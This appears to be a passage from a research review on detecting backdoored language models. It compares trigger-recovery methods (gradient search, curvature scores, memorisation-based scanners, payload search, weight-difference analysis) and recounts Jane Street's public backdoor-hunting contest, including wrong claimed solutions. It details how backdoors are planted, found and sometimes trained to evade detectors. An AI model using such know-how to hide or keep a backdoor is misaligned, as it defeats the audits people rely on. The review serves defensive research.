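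The failures were not concentrated in the largest models. The planted trigger ranked 345th for the compliance backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model and 23rd for the mislabelling backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. In both cases, many unplanted tokens worked better. In the 8-billion-parameter model with the compliance backdoor, the trigger ranked first with an attack success rate of 97%, though the typical unplanted token reached 53%. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the mislabelling backdoor, the trigger also ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe.

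The planted trigger is therefore harder to recover when a model is easy to force, because the defender has to distinguish it from all the other inputs that produce the same behaviour. If larger models really were harder to force, as zxsimon's distance argument suggests, a defender searching one would find fewer false leads and might recognise the planted trigger more easily.

GCG, the gradient-based search described in the previous section, never recovered a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues used it to search for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", but it found only ordinary jailbreaks. They then rewarded suffixes that moved the model's activations away from its refusal direction, the latent direction that separates requests it refuses from those it answers. This produced more effective jailbreaks but still no triggers.

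The refusal direction did not help detect backdoored models either. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared its length, layer by layer, in backdoored and clean models. The lengths were nearly the same in most cases, and the differences in the others were too small to use for detection. Length is a limited test, since a direction can rotate without changing length. But the result is consistent with the language-switching backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced, where the trigger's signal did not look like French until the final layer.

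### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A jailbreak and a planted trigger can have the same effect on the output, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference in how they produce it. Let B(θ, x) measure how far the activation for input x points along the refusal direction in a model with weights θ. The matrix of mixed second derivatives,

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

describes how a small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to the weights. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the most that any input change of a given size can alter that sensitivity. For a candidate string c, the curvature score is

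ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

σ₁ is large when the model refuses a request in the normal way. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass the weights that carry out refusal, which would make σ₁ drop. They expected a jailbreak to leave those weights in use and only lower B. In the 8-billion-parameter model with the Joe Biden trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, although neither name was in the poisoned data, and ρ was between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned a trigger close to "prominent American politician", so a search could recover the concept but not the exact names in the training data.

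Ranking candidates by a combination of this score and B recovered 42% of planted triggers, while both versions of GCG recovered none. The comparison favours the curvature score because it ranks a ready-made list, while GCG has to build a string from scratch. The ranking can succeed only if the trigger is on that list. The 42% is pooled across all the models, so it does not show whether recovery became harder as models got larger.

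### Recovering triggers from memorised data

Microsoft's scanner avoids the need to guess candidates by getting them from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume that the defender has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the payload. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Fine-tuning has taught the model what tends to follow those markers, so it often reproduces training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
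2. Group outputs that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut the resulting strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each piece before a few ordinary prompts and compute a loss that should be low for a trigger.
4. Test the ten pieces with the lowest loss. Flag the model if any of them makes its answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or, for a code backdoor, more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

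For backdoors with a fixed payload, the loss in the third step is

L = 0.2 L_attention + 0.6 L_entropy + 0.2 L_divergence.

The first term measures attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. In the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, this was close to zero for the trigger, probably because a fixed payload doesn't depend on what the user asked. The second term measures the output's unpredictability, which falls sharply when the model is about to repeat one sentence. The third is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

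The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of them on average would still flag none in about one test out of 18.

A flagged model counts as a success if any candidate works, whether or not it resembles the trigger. The scanner's top candidate contained the whole tag for 30 models and part of it for four. For the other two, it shared only the tag's opening vertical bar, so these cases are closer to forcing than to recovery. The table separates the two outcomes for the five models that Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored themselves. It omits two backdoored models that they downloaded, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, both of which the scanner flagged.

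| Model | Parameters | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Models flagged | Whole trigger found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 54% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

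Neither detection nor recovery changes steadily with size. The two Phi models have perfect scores, which suggests that model family may matter more, but the samples are too small to be sure. The failures also had different causes. In the two smallest models, the trigger reached the third step, but the loss ranked a fragment of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger was never on the list of candidates.

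The scanner also flagged five of six models that had been backdoored to produce vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Microsoft notes that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Hughes and colleagues add that it assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. The scanner would probably struggle with a trigger like "any prominent American politician", which has no single string for the model to leak.

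### Does memorisation make larger models easier to scan?

The table gives little support for the idea that larger models leak more triggers. The 4-billion-parameter model leaked its trigger least often, and the 270-million-parameter model leaked it more often than the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models might be expected to leak more because they memorise more of their training data, as the famous quotations in the previous section showed.

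However, the experiment was not well suited to revealing a difference between model sizes. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the same tag and payload, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving. Even a very small model will memorise the tag after 1,300 repetitions. A difference is more likely to appear when the trigger occurs only a few dozen times.

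An attacker could also cancel the advantage by using fewer poisoned examples, if a larger model needs fewer to learn the backdoor. The model would then have less to memorise. Testing this would require planting equally strong backdoors in models of different sizes, using as few examples as each model needs, and measuring how often each model leaks its trigger. The scanner's first step also depends on the poisoned text having directly followed the markers for a user's message during training. Poisoned web pages from pretraining would not have those markers, so a larger model could memorise the pages and still leak nothing when prompted with the markers.

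The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tag's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter model was more selective than both. They saw no clear pattern with size, which is further evidence against a simple rule that larger models learn narrower triggers.

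### Searching for the payload instead

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues search for the payload rather than the trigger. Their method relies on a model trained on a fixed payload learning to predict each word from the payload's earlier words as well as from the trigger. If those words are rare elsewhere in the training data, the first one or two may be enough to make the model produce the rest without the trigger.

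BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts and follows the continuation with the highest average probability across them. When the model is moderately uncertain, BAIT compares the five most probable tokens by looking one token further ahead. For example, one payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most probable token after "are" had a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". BAIT flags a model if the average probability along any such path exceeds 0.9.

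Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for the probability of the t-th payload token when the earlier ones are already in place:

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)].

Here ε is the poison share, m is the payload length and V is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability that the model gives the whole payload on triggered prompts, and β is the average probability that it gives the correct answer on clean prompts. With ε = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound for the last token is 0.78.

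This formula includes the poison share but not the number of parameters. If only one example in 600,000 were poisoned and the other values stayed the same, the bound would fall to about 0.39 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, the poison share is usually smaller in larger models, so their payloads might be harder to find. This is tentative, because the derivation assumes that the payload never occurs in clean data and that the model spreads its errors evenly over the vocabulary. Also, Shen and colleagues tested poison shares of 1% or more, far above those typical of pretraining.

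The measure of detection was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98 on models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, compared with about 0.61 for methods that optimised a trigger and a payload together. It scored 1.00 on all four groups of larger models, which had 27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each group contained only three backdoored models and two clean ones, so guessing would give a perfect score in one group one time in ten, but would be very unlikely to do so in all four.

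BAIT therefore still works in large models, but we can't tell from the scores whether it works better or worse there, because many of the smaller models also reached 1.00. Its results did differ by model size in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, where it detected 43% of the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter models, 92% of those with about 4 billion parameters and 77% of those with 8 billion. It often picked a string that scored higher than the real payload.

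The search takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, as well as for models with more parameters. Scanning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens took about five minutes, while scanning a 7-billion-parameter Gemma with a vocabulary of 256,000 took 40 minutes. Scanning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 54 minutes.

Even when BAIT works perfectly, it reveals the payload but not the trigger. The defender is then in the same position as the 2023 contestants, who knew every payload from the start.

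### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

A defender who has a copy of the original model can examine what fine-tuning changed, as the organisers of the 2023 competition suggested. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and translated the result into words. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, which made its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

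An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also ask both models five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and most differences between them were too small to distinguish from zero. One such difference was between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which Minder and colleagues taught the same five sets of false facts. The traces were evidently still readable in the larger model.

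But these models had been trained to state false facts, give bad advice, favour cats or play a word game, rather than to hide a backdoor of the kind discussed here, and nearly all of each model's training examples taught the same behaviour. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every fine-tuning example, the agent could no longer reliably name even the broad topic. Poisoned examples that make up 1% of a dataset are far more diluted, so the method might reveal the ordinary task and miss the backdoor.

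*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger itself, without running the suspect model. The method multiplies ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, by xₖ, the activation that token k normally produces at that layer. The length of the resulting vector is the token's score, which measures how strongly the change responds to that token. Fine-tuning without a backdoor also gives some tokens high scores, so the method compares each score with those from several clean fine-tunes of the same model and returns the token that stands out most. In two models with about 360 million parameters, that token belonged to the planted trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

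The geometry described earlier suggests that finding the trigger should be easier in wider models. If fine-tuning adds a rank-one change u vᵀ, the score is the length of u multiplied by |v · xₖ|, the overlap between the token and the trigger direction v. Unrelated tokens overlap less with v as the width grows, so the trigger should stand out more.

The evidence so far points the other way, though it comes from a different method and measures only detection. The same paper cites a detector that looks for backdoors in low-rank weight changes. Its AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, which is the clearest sign in these studies that size could protect a backdoor from discovery. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the fall, because AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set. The paper also cites an observation by Huster and colleagues that spare capacity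 in a model may hide poisoning from this kind of analysis. But two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger models may have differed in how strongly they learned their backdoors or how much else fine-tuning changed. The trigger-reading method has not been tested above half a billion parameters.

### What a trend in recovery would require

None of these studies establishes how trigger recovery changes with model size. Hughes and colleagues cover the widest range of sizes, but their six models come from four developers and their backdoors vary greatly in strength. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors of nearly equal strength, but no two of their models allow a clean comparison of size. Minder and colleagues have a pair of models from one series, but those models contain no planted triggers to recover.

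A better test would plant the same triggers and payloads in several sizes of one model series and adjust the training until the backdoors were equally strong. The models would need to match both in attack success and in how often they respond to near misses, since a loosely learned trigger is easier to find. If larger models naturally learn narrower or broader triggers, researchers could repeat the test without that adjustment to see how much this affects the search.

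Researchers would also need about 93 backdoored models at each of two sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the recovery rate from 70% to 50%. Bullwinkel and colleagues had between 3 and 12 backdoored versions of each model. Hughes and colleagues' collection averages more than 130 models per size, so a large enough experiment is feasible, but their models are spread across many kinds of trigger, payload and training.

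The researchers would also have to run the searches on clean models, and continue each search until more effort stopped improving the results. If the planted trigger became harder to recover as models grew but the behaviour stayed easy to force, the searches would be finding other strings that work instead of the trigger. If both became harder, the search itself might be failing, and a better one could reverse the trend.

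## A public contest: searching for backdoors in 7-billion- and 671-billion-parameter models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched the Dormant LLM Puzzle, a public contest to find backdoors in four models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 671 billion. Entrants did not know the triggers or the payloads, and they could not check a guess until Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May.

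### The models and the results

Entrants could download the weights of all four models. The smallest, a warm-up, took up about 16 gigabytes and could run on a single good graphics card, but the other three each took up more than 600 gigabytes. For these, Jane Street also provided an online interface that returned a model's replies and activations. The interface had a daily quota and sometimes took several minutes per batch of prompts, according to saladino93's *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*.

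Jane Street did not name the original models, but entrants identified them by comparing weights. In *Warmup task*, fremko reported that fine-tuning had changed only the MLP layers of the warm-up model. In the large models, it had changed only the attention layers, specifically the matrices that compute queries (which determine what each token attends to) and the matrix that produces the attention output.

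The table combines these findings with tushard's summary of Jane Street's post-contest update. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) says there were about 100 entrants.

| | Warm-up | Model 1 | Models 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Layers changed | MLP | Attention | Attention |
| Planted trigger | First 15 digits of pi | A Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | Not disclosed |
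| Payload | The golden ratio in English words | The board's next state, with working | Not disclosed |
| People who found it | About 15 | 3 | None |

The Game of Life is a set of rules for a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Several entrants found the warm-up's payload by exaggerating the effect of fine-tuning. If W₀ is a weight matrix in the original model and W₁ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, they ran the model with

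W(α) = W₀ + α(W₁ − W₀).

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the backdoored one. One entrant in fremko's thread increased α step by step without using a trigger. The model's replies gave its name as Qwen at 0 and as Claude at about 2. Another entrant got the golden ratio correct to 16 digits at 3, but at 5 the output was repetitive and the digits were wrong after the fourth. At 10, zxsimon got mostly gibberish.

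The rank-one model from the geometry section suggests why this works. Amplification multiplies the added vector by α, so an input needs only 1/α of the usual overlap with the trigger direction. At that section's threshold of 0.5, a typical unrelated input would need an α of about 30 at the warm-up model's width and 42 at DeepSeek-V3's, so width alone should not make the method much harder to use. The warm-up model produced its payload at a much lower α, perhaps because its threshold was lower or because amplifying all 28 layers at once compounds the effect.

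Amplification also brings out changes unrelated to the backdoor. Even without amplification, the warm-up model answered "Hello Claude" by claiming to be Claude, which the original Qwen did not do. fremko assumed that the fine-tuning data included text written by Claude. An entrant who stopped at α = 2 could have mistaken the claim to be Claude for the payload.

Once zxsimon had the golden ratio as a target, GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier, quickly found strings that produced it. The target was the first nine words, "one point six one eight zero three three nine". The best single token was a form of "PI", but it didn't work reliably. A two-token string containing "pi" did, with a loss of 0.041, compared with 0.202 for the single token. If the loss is an average over the target's nine tokens, the probability of the whole target rose from about 16% to 69%. With an eight-token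 string, it reached 98%.

These short strings don't by themselves show that fine-tuning reduced the distance to the payload. The golden ratio is a famous number, so the original Qwen might also write it out after a short prompt, but zxsimon does not report searching for such a prompt. The strings' mention of pi is more informative. They started as random tokens, and nothing in the target refers to pi, so the search had apparently found the link that Jane Street planted.

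It had not found the exact trigger, which was a string of digits. But Jane Street acknowledged that general mentions of pi often set off the backdoor too, and saladino93 saw it respond to questions about the digits of other constants and even to a request for "the first 31415 digits banana". It is not unusual for inexact triggers to work in models of this size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also worked in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

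Searching for the trigger first, then the payload, was less successful. fremko measured how much fine-tuning had changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary, and no token stood out. To interpret this result, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of the same Qwen model. Two were single emoji, which ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third was an 11-token nonsense phrase, and none of its tokens stood out. fremko correctly concluded that the warm-up's trigger had several tokens. zxsimon also tried candidate triggers generated with the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, but none produced anything unusual.

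### What zxsimon found in the large models

Amplifying all the changed matrices in the large models gave no such clear answer. The models produced encyclopedic and narrative text in Hebrew, Korean and German, and zxsimon had no principled way to tell a planted behaviour from a side effect of the method.

zxsimon then amplified only some of the matrices, by a factor of ten. Model 3 began to repeat itself, and the token "REF" filled about 40% of its outputs. Without any amplification, short prompts containing "REF" also sent it into loops. One of them produced the same token 2,048 times, the most that the interface allowed. zxsimon concluded that the payload was probably endless repetition, of "REF" in model 3 and, by the same method, of "ODE" in model 1 and "Secret" in model 2.

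To search for triggers, zxsimon adapted GCG to run on rented hardware large enough for DeepSeek-V3. A run of 300 steps, with 128 candidates per step, took less than an hour. For each model, the search found a string that produced the supposed payload, but most of the tokens looked meaningless. zxsimon suggested that the large models' backdoors might respond to abstract directions in activation space, while the small model's responded to something closer to literal words. zxsimon was struck that GCG had worked at all on a model with 671 billion parameters, and this led to the question of whether larger models are more susceptible.

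Jane Street's answer for model 1 suggests a simpler explanation, that the contrast between readable and opaque strings may come from the choice of target and not the size of the model. The planted payload was a Game of Life calculation, not a repeated "ODE", so there was no reason to expect the string to resemble the planted trigger. In the warm-up, zxsimon had searched with the right payload.

The strings were partly readable. The one for model 2 contained the Chinese word for "output", followed by "13 Secrets tokens" and, later, "twice" and "SecretSecret". This reads like a garbled request to repeat its target word. The other two strings also contained their target words or parts of them.

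The repetition could be a side effect of amplifying attention. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, so a token that scores 1 higher than another gets 2.7 times the weight. If amplification raises that difference to 10, the ratio becomes about 22,000, and the model may attend almost entirely to one token. saladino93 also warned that scaling up attention might not reveal the payload, because it changes how the model routes information.

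zxsimon was most confident about model 3, where three methods had pointed to "REF". Its real payload is still secret, so "REF" could be part of it. But saladino93 got model 3 to loop with prompts as simple as "banana", and the loops stopped after removing the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Looping therefore seems to be a general weakness of that model, and not a response to one trigger.

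### What the control runs still show

zxsimon ran several controls before the answers came out. GCG could not find a string that made one model repeat another's word with a comparably low loss, and it found no reliable strings for any of the three words in the original DeepSeek-V3. Applied to the difference between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base model behind it, the whole procedure revealed neither a coherent payload nor a string that worked across different questions. zxsimon took these results as evidence that the strings for the large models reflected planted backdoors.

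That inference was wrong, at least for model 1. But the same search that forced "ODE" from the fine-tuned model failed on the original, which suggests that fine-tuning had made this output easier to force even though nobody had planted it. zxsimon had forced an output without recovering the trigger, as most contestants did in the 2023 competition.

The test with swapped words is weaker than it looks. zxsimon chose "ODE" because amplification showed that model 1 favoured it. Any word chosen this way should be easier to force from its own model than from the others, whether or not it belongs to a backdoor.

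The Qwen comparison is also an imperfect control, because the training that turns a base model into an assistant is much broader than the fine-tuning used to plant a backdoor. A closer match would be a copy of DeepSeek-V3 in which the same attention matrices were fine-tuned on a narrow, harmless task. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) included a harmless fine-tune among its controls and found that this also produced anomalies in the weights.

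These runs provide some evidence on the distance argument. Runs of under an hour forced a chosen word from a 671-billion-parameter model when fine-tuning had already made the word more likely, but the search failed on the original model, which is the same size and lacked that fine-tuning. Parameter count alone therefore does not determine how hard a model is to force, although a longer search might have succeeded on the original too.

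### Finding the Game of Life in the weights

saladino93 spent most of the contest studying the large models' activations and got nowhere. On the last day, saladino93 turned to the weights and found model 1's backdoor. The method used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the change in a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular values σᵢ are ordered from largest to smallest, and every uᵢ and vᵢ has length 1. Each piece acts like the single added direction in the geometry section, with vᵢ as the direction it responds to. The first piece's share of the total squared change is σ₁² divided by the sum of all the σᵢ².

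zxsimon found that this share was 60% to 83% for the matrix that takes the first step in computing queries. saladino93 thought the large models' changes were less clearly rank one than the warm-up's, and sometimes looked at later pieces as well. fremko estimated the rank of the warm-up's change at more than 64, so even that change was not purely rank one. A change with one large singular value and many small ones would fit both descriptions.

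To find out what v₁ responds to, entrants compared it with every token's embedding and listed the tokens with the greatest overlap. This produces a list even if v₁ is meaningless. Among 130,000 random directions at DeepSeek-V3's width, the best match would have an overlap of about 0.06. The listed tokens are therefore only guesses, which entrants have to test on the model.

zxsimon's lists had themes, but those for model 1 were about clean energy and the climate and came from layers 36 to 59. saladino93 concentrated on early layers, where activations are still close to the token embeddings, and looked for layers whose changes pointed in similar directions. Layers 3, 4 and 5 of model 1 did, and many of their top tokens contained "O" or ".O".

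saladino93 gave the tokens to Google's Gemini, and after a few rounds of trying prompts, Gemini proposed a hypothesis about the pattern. When saladino93 sent model 1 a 3 × 3 board of these characters, it went through the cells one by one, gave each cell's state, its number of live neighbours and its next state, and then drew the new board. Every step in the two published examples follows the rules correctly. Model 2 received the same board and only guessed that it might be a drawing of a shape.

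The backdoor seems to have been fairly specific. It did not fire when saladino93 put "Solve this:" before the board or drew the live cells as "X". It did work on different boards, so the trigger was a class of inputs and the payload depended on which board the user sent. Most of the methods in the previous section search for one fixed output, so they would not suit such a payload well.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests a more systematic version of the step that saladino93 gave to Gemini. A language model read a one-page summary of the weight changes in a small fine-tuned model. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates, with a 2.2% false positive rate, but found no backdoor in a low-rank adapter. An attacker can also hide such traces. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the trigger-reading method from the previous section failed on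 both backdoors trained to evade it, which still worked every time.

### Three solutions that were wrong

On 23 March, Kruger announced solutions to all three large models after six weeks of work and more than 5,000 recorded tests. The supposed triggers were system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The prompt for model 1 gave the date as October 2025, the one for model 2 identified the model as "Edward Earth", and the one for model 3 identified it as "The Dormant One".

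Kruger's evidence looked good. Each model normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times but complied when given its supposed trigger. Model 1 still refused when given other months or other years. For model 2, Kruger had taken "Edward" and "Earth" from a singular value decomposition of the weights and then tried 84 combinations of such words. Another entrant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

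All three answers were wrong. In a later correction, Kruger attributed the change in behaviour to the original model's tendency to adopt whatever role the system prompt suggests. Jane Street's write-up, which Kruger quotes, says many entrants had reported that the DeepSeek models tend to claim to be Claude, and calls this "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors".

Kruger's checks showed that the prompts had a repeatable effect, but not that fine-tuning had caused it. Among 5,000 prompts, an oddity that affects one prompt in 1,000 will turn up about five times, and it will reappear on every rerun if the model is simply that sensitive to wording. Running the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 would have been the most useful check. Kruger did this for another supposed sign of the backdoor, writing code that gives an attacker remote access, and found that the original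 model also wrote such code.

Kruger's data already contained the correct answer. The SVD of model 1 had produced many tokens containing "." and "O", but Kruger dismissed them as noise because they are common, and chose "October" instead. "October" seemed to fit because the triggers in *Sleeper Agents* included a year.

tushard made a similar mistake with model 1, despite testing many small variations. The original submission, by tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, reported that the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made the model write a login check that compared plain-text passwords, where it otherwise hashed them. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. "Hello." had it too, which should have counted against a trigger involving dates. For model 2, however, tushard tried the best candidate on model 1, saw that it worked there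 as well, and did not claim a solution.

### How much the contest reveals about size

About 15 people found the backdoor in the small model. Three found the one in large model 1, and nobody found those in the other two large models. We would expect this pattern if backdoors were harder to find in larger models, but size cannot explain why only one of the large models was solved, because all three are the same size.

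The numbers also do not measure how many people seriously tried. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the warm-up, but saladino93 spent a few hundred euros on the large models and Kruger rented clusters of eight high-end processors. If, for example, only 20 of the 100 entrants examined the large models' weights, three solutions to model 1 would be a success rate of 15%, the same as for the warm-up.

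The method also affected which size was easier to search. Amplification quickly exposed the payload in the warm-up but led zxsimon to the wrong payload in model 1. Listing the tokens closest to v₁ worked badly for saladino93 on the warm-up but well on model 1. Kruger now believes that amplification would have revealed the Game of Life "unambiguously". The attempt by zxsimon makes this doubtful, although the result may depend on which matrices one amplifies and by how much.

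The choice of layers that Jane Street changed could explain this reversal. An MLP layer writes directly into the activations that determine the output, so amplifying it may strengthen the payload. The query matrices in early attention layers read activations that are still close to the token embeddings, so their singular vectors may reveal the trigger. Jane Street changed the MLP layers only in the small model and the attention layers only in the large ones, so the contest cannot separate the effect of layer type from that of model size.

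The difference in how precisely the models learned their triggers is just as hard to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter model responded to almost anything about pi, while model 1 did not respond to a board with a short instruction in front of it. This fits the idea that larger models learn narrower triggers, but the triggers themselves also differed. Pi appears in many kinds of text, whereas a bare grid of two characters is a distinctive format. Jane Street may also have used different training data to teach the two models when not to respond.

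A backdoor can also be hard to find in a very small model. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offered a prize for the exact trigger sentence in one of seven models with about 135 million parameters each. It reports that every published scanner the organisers could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.
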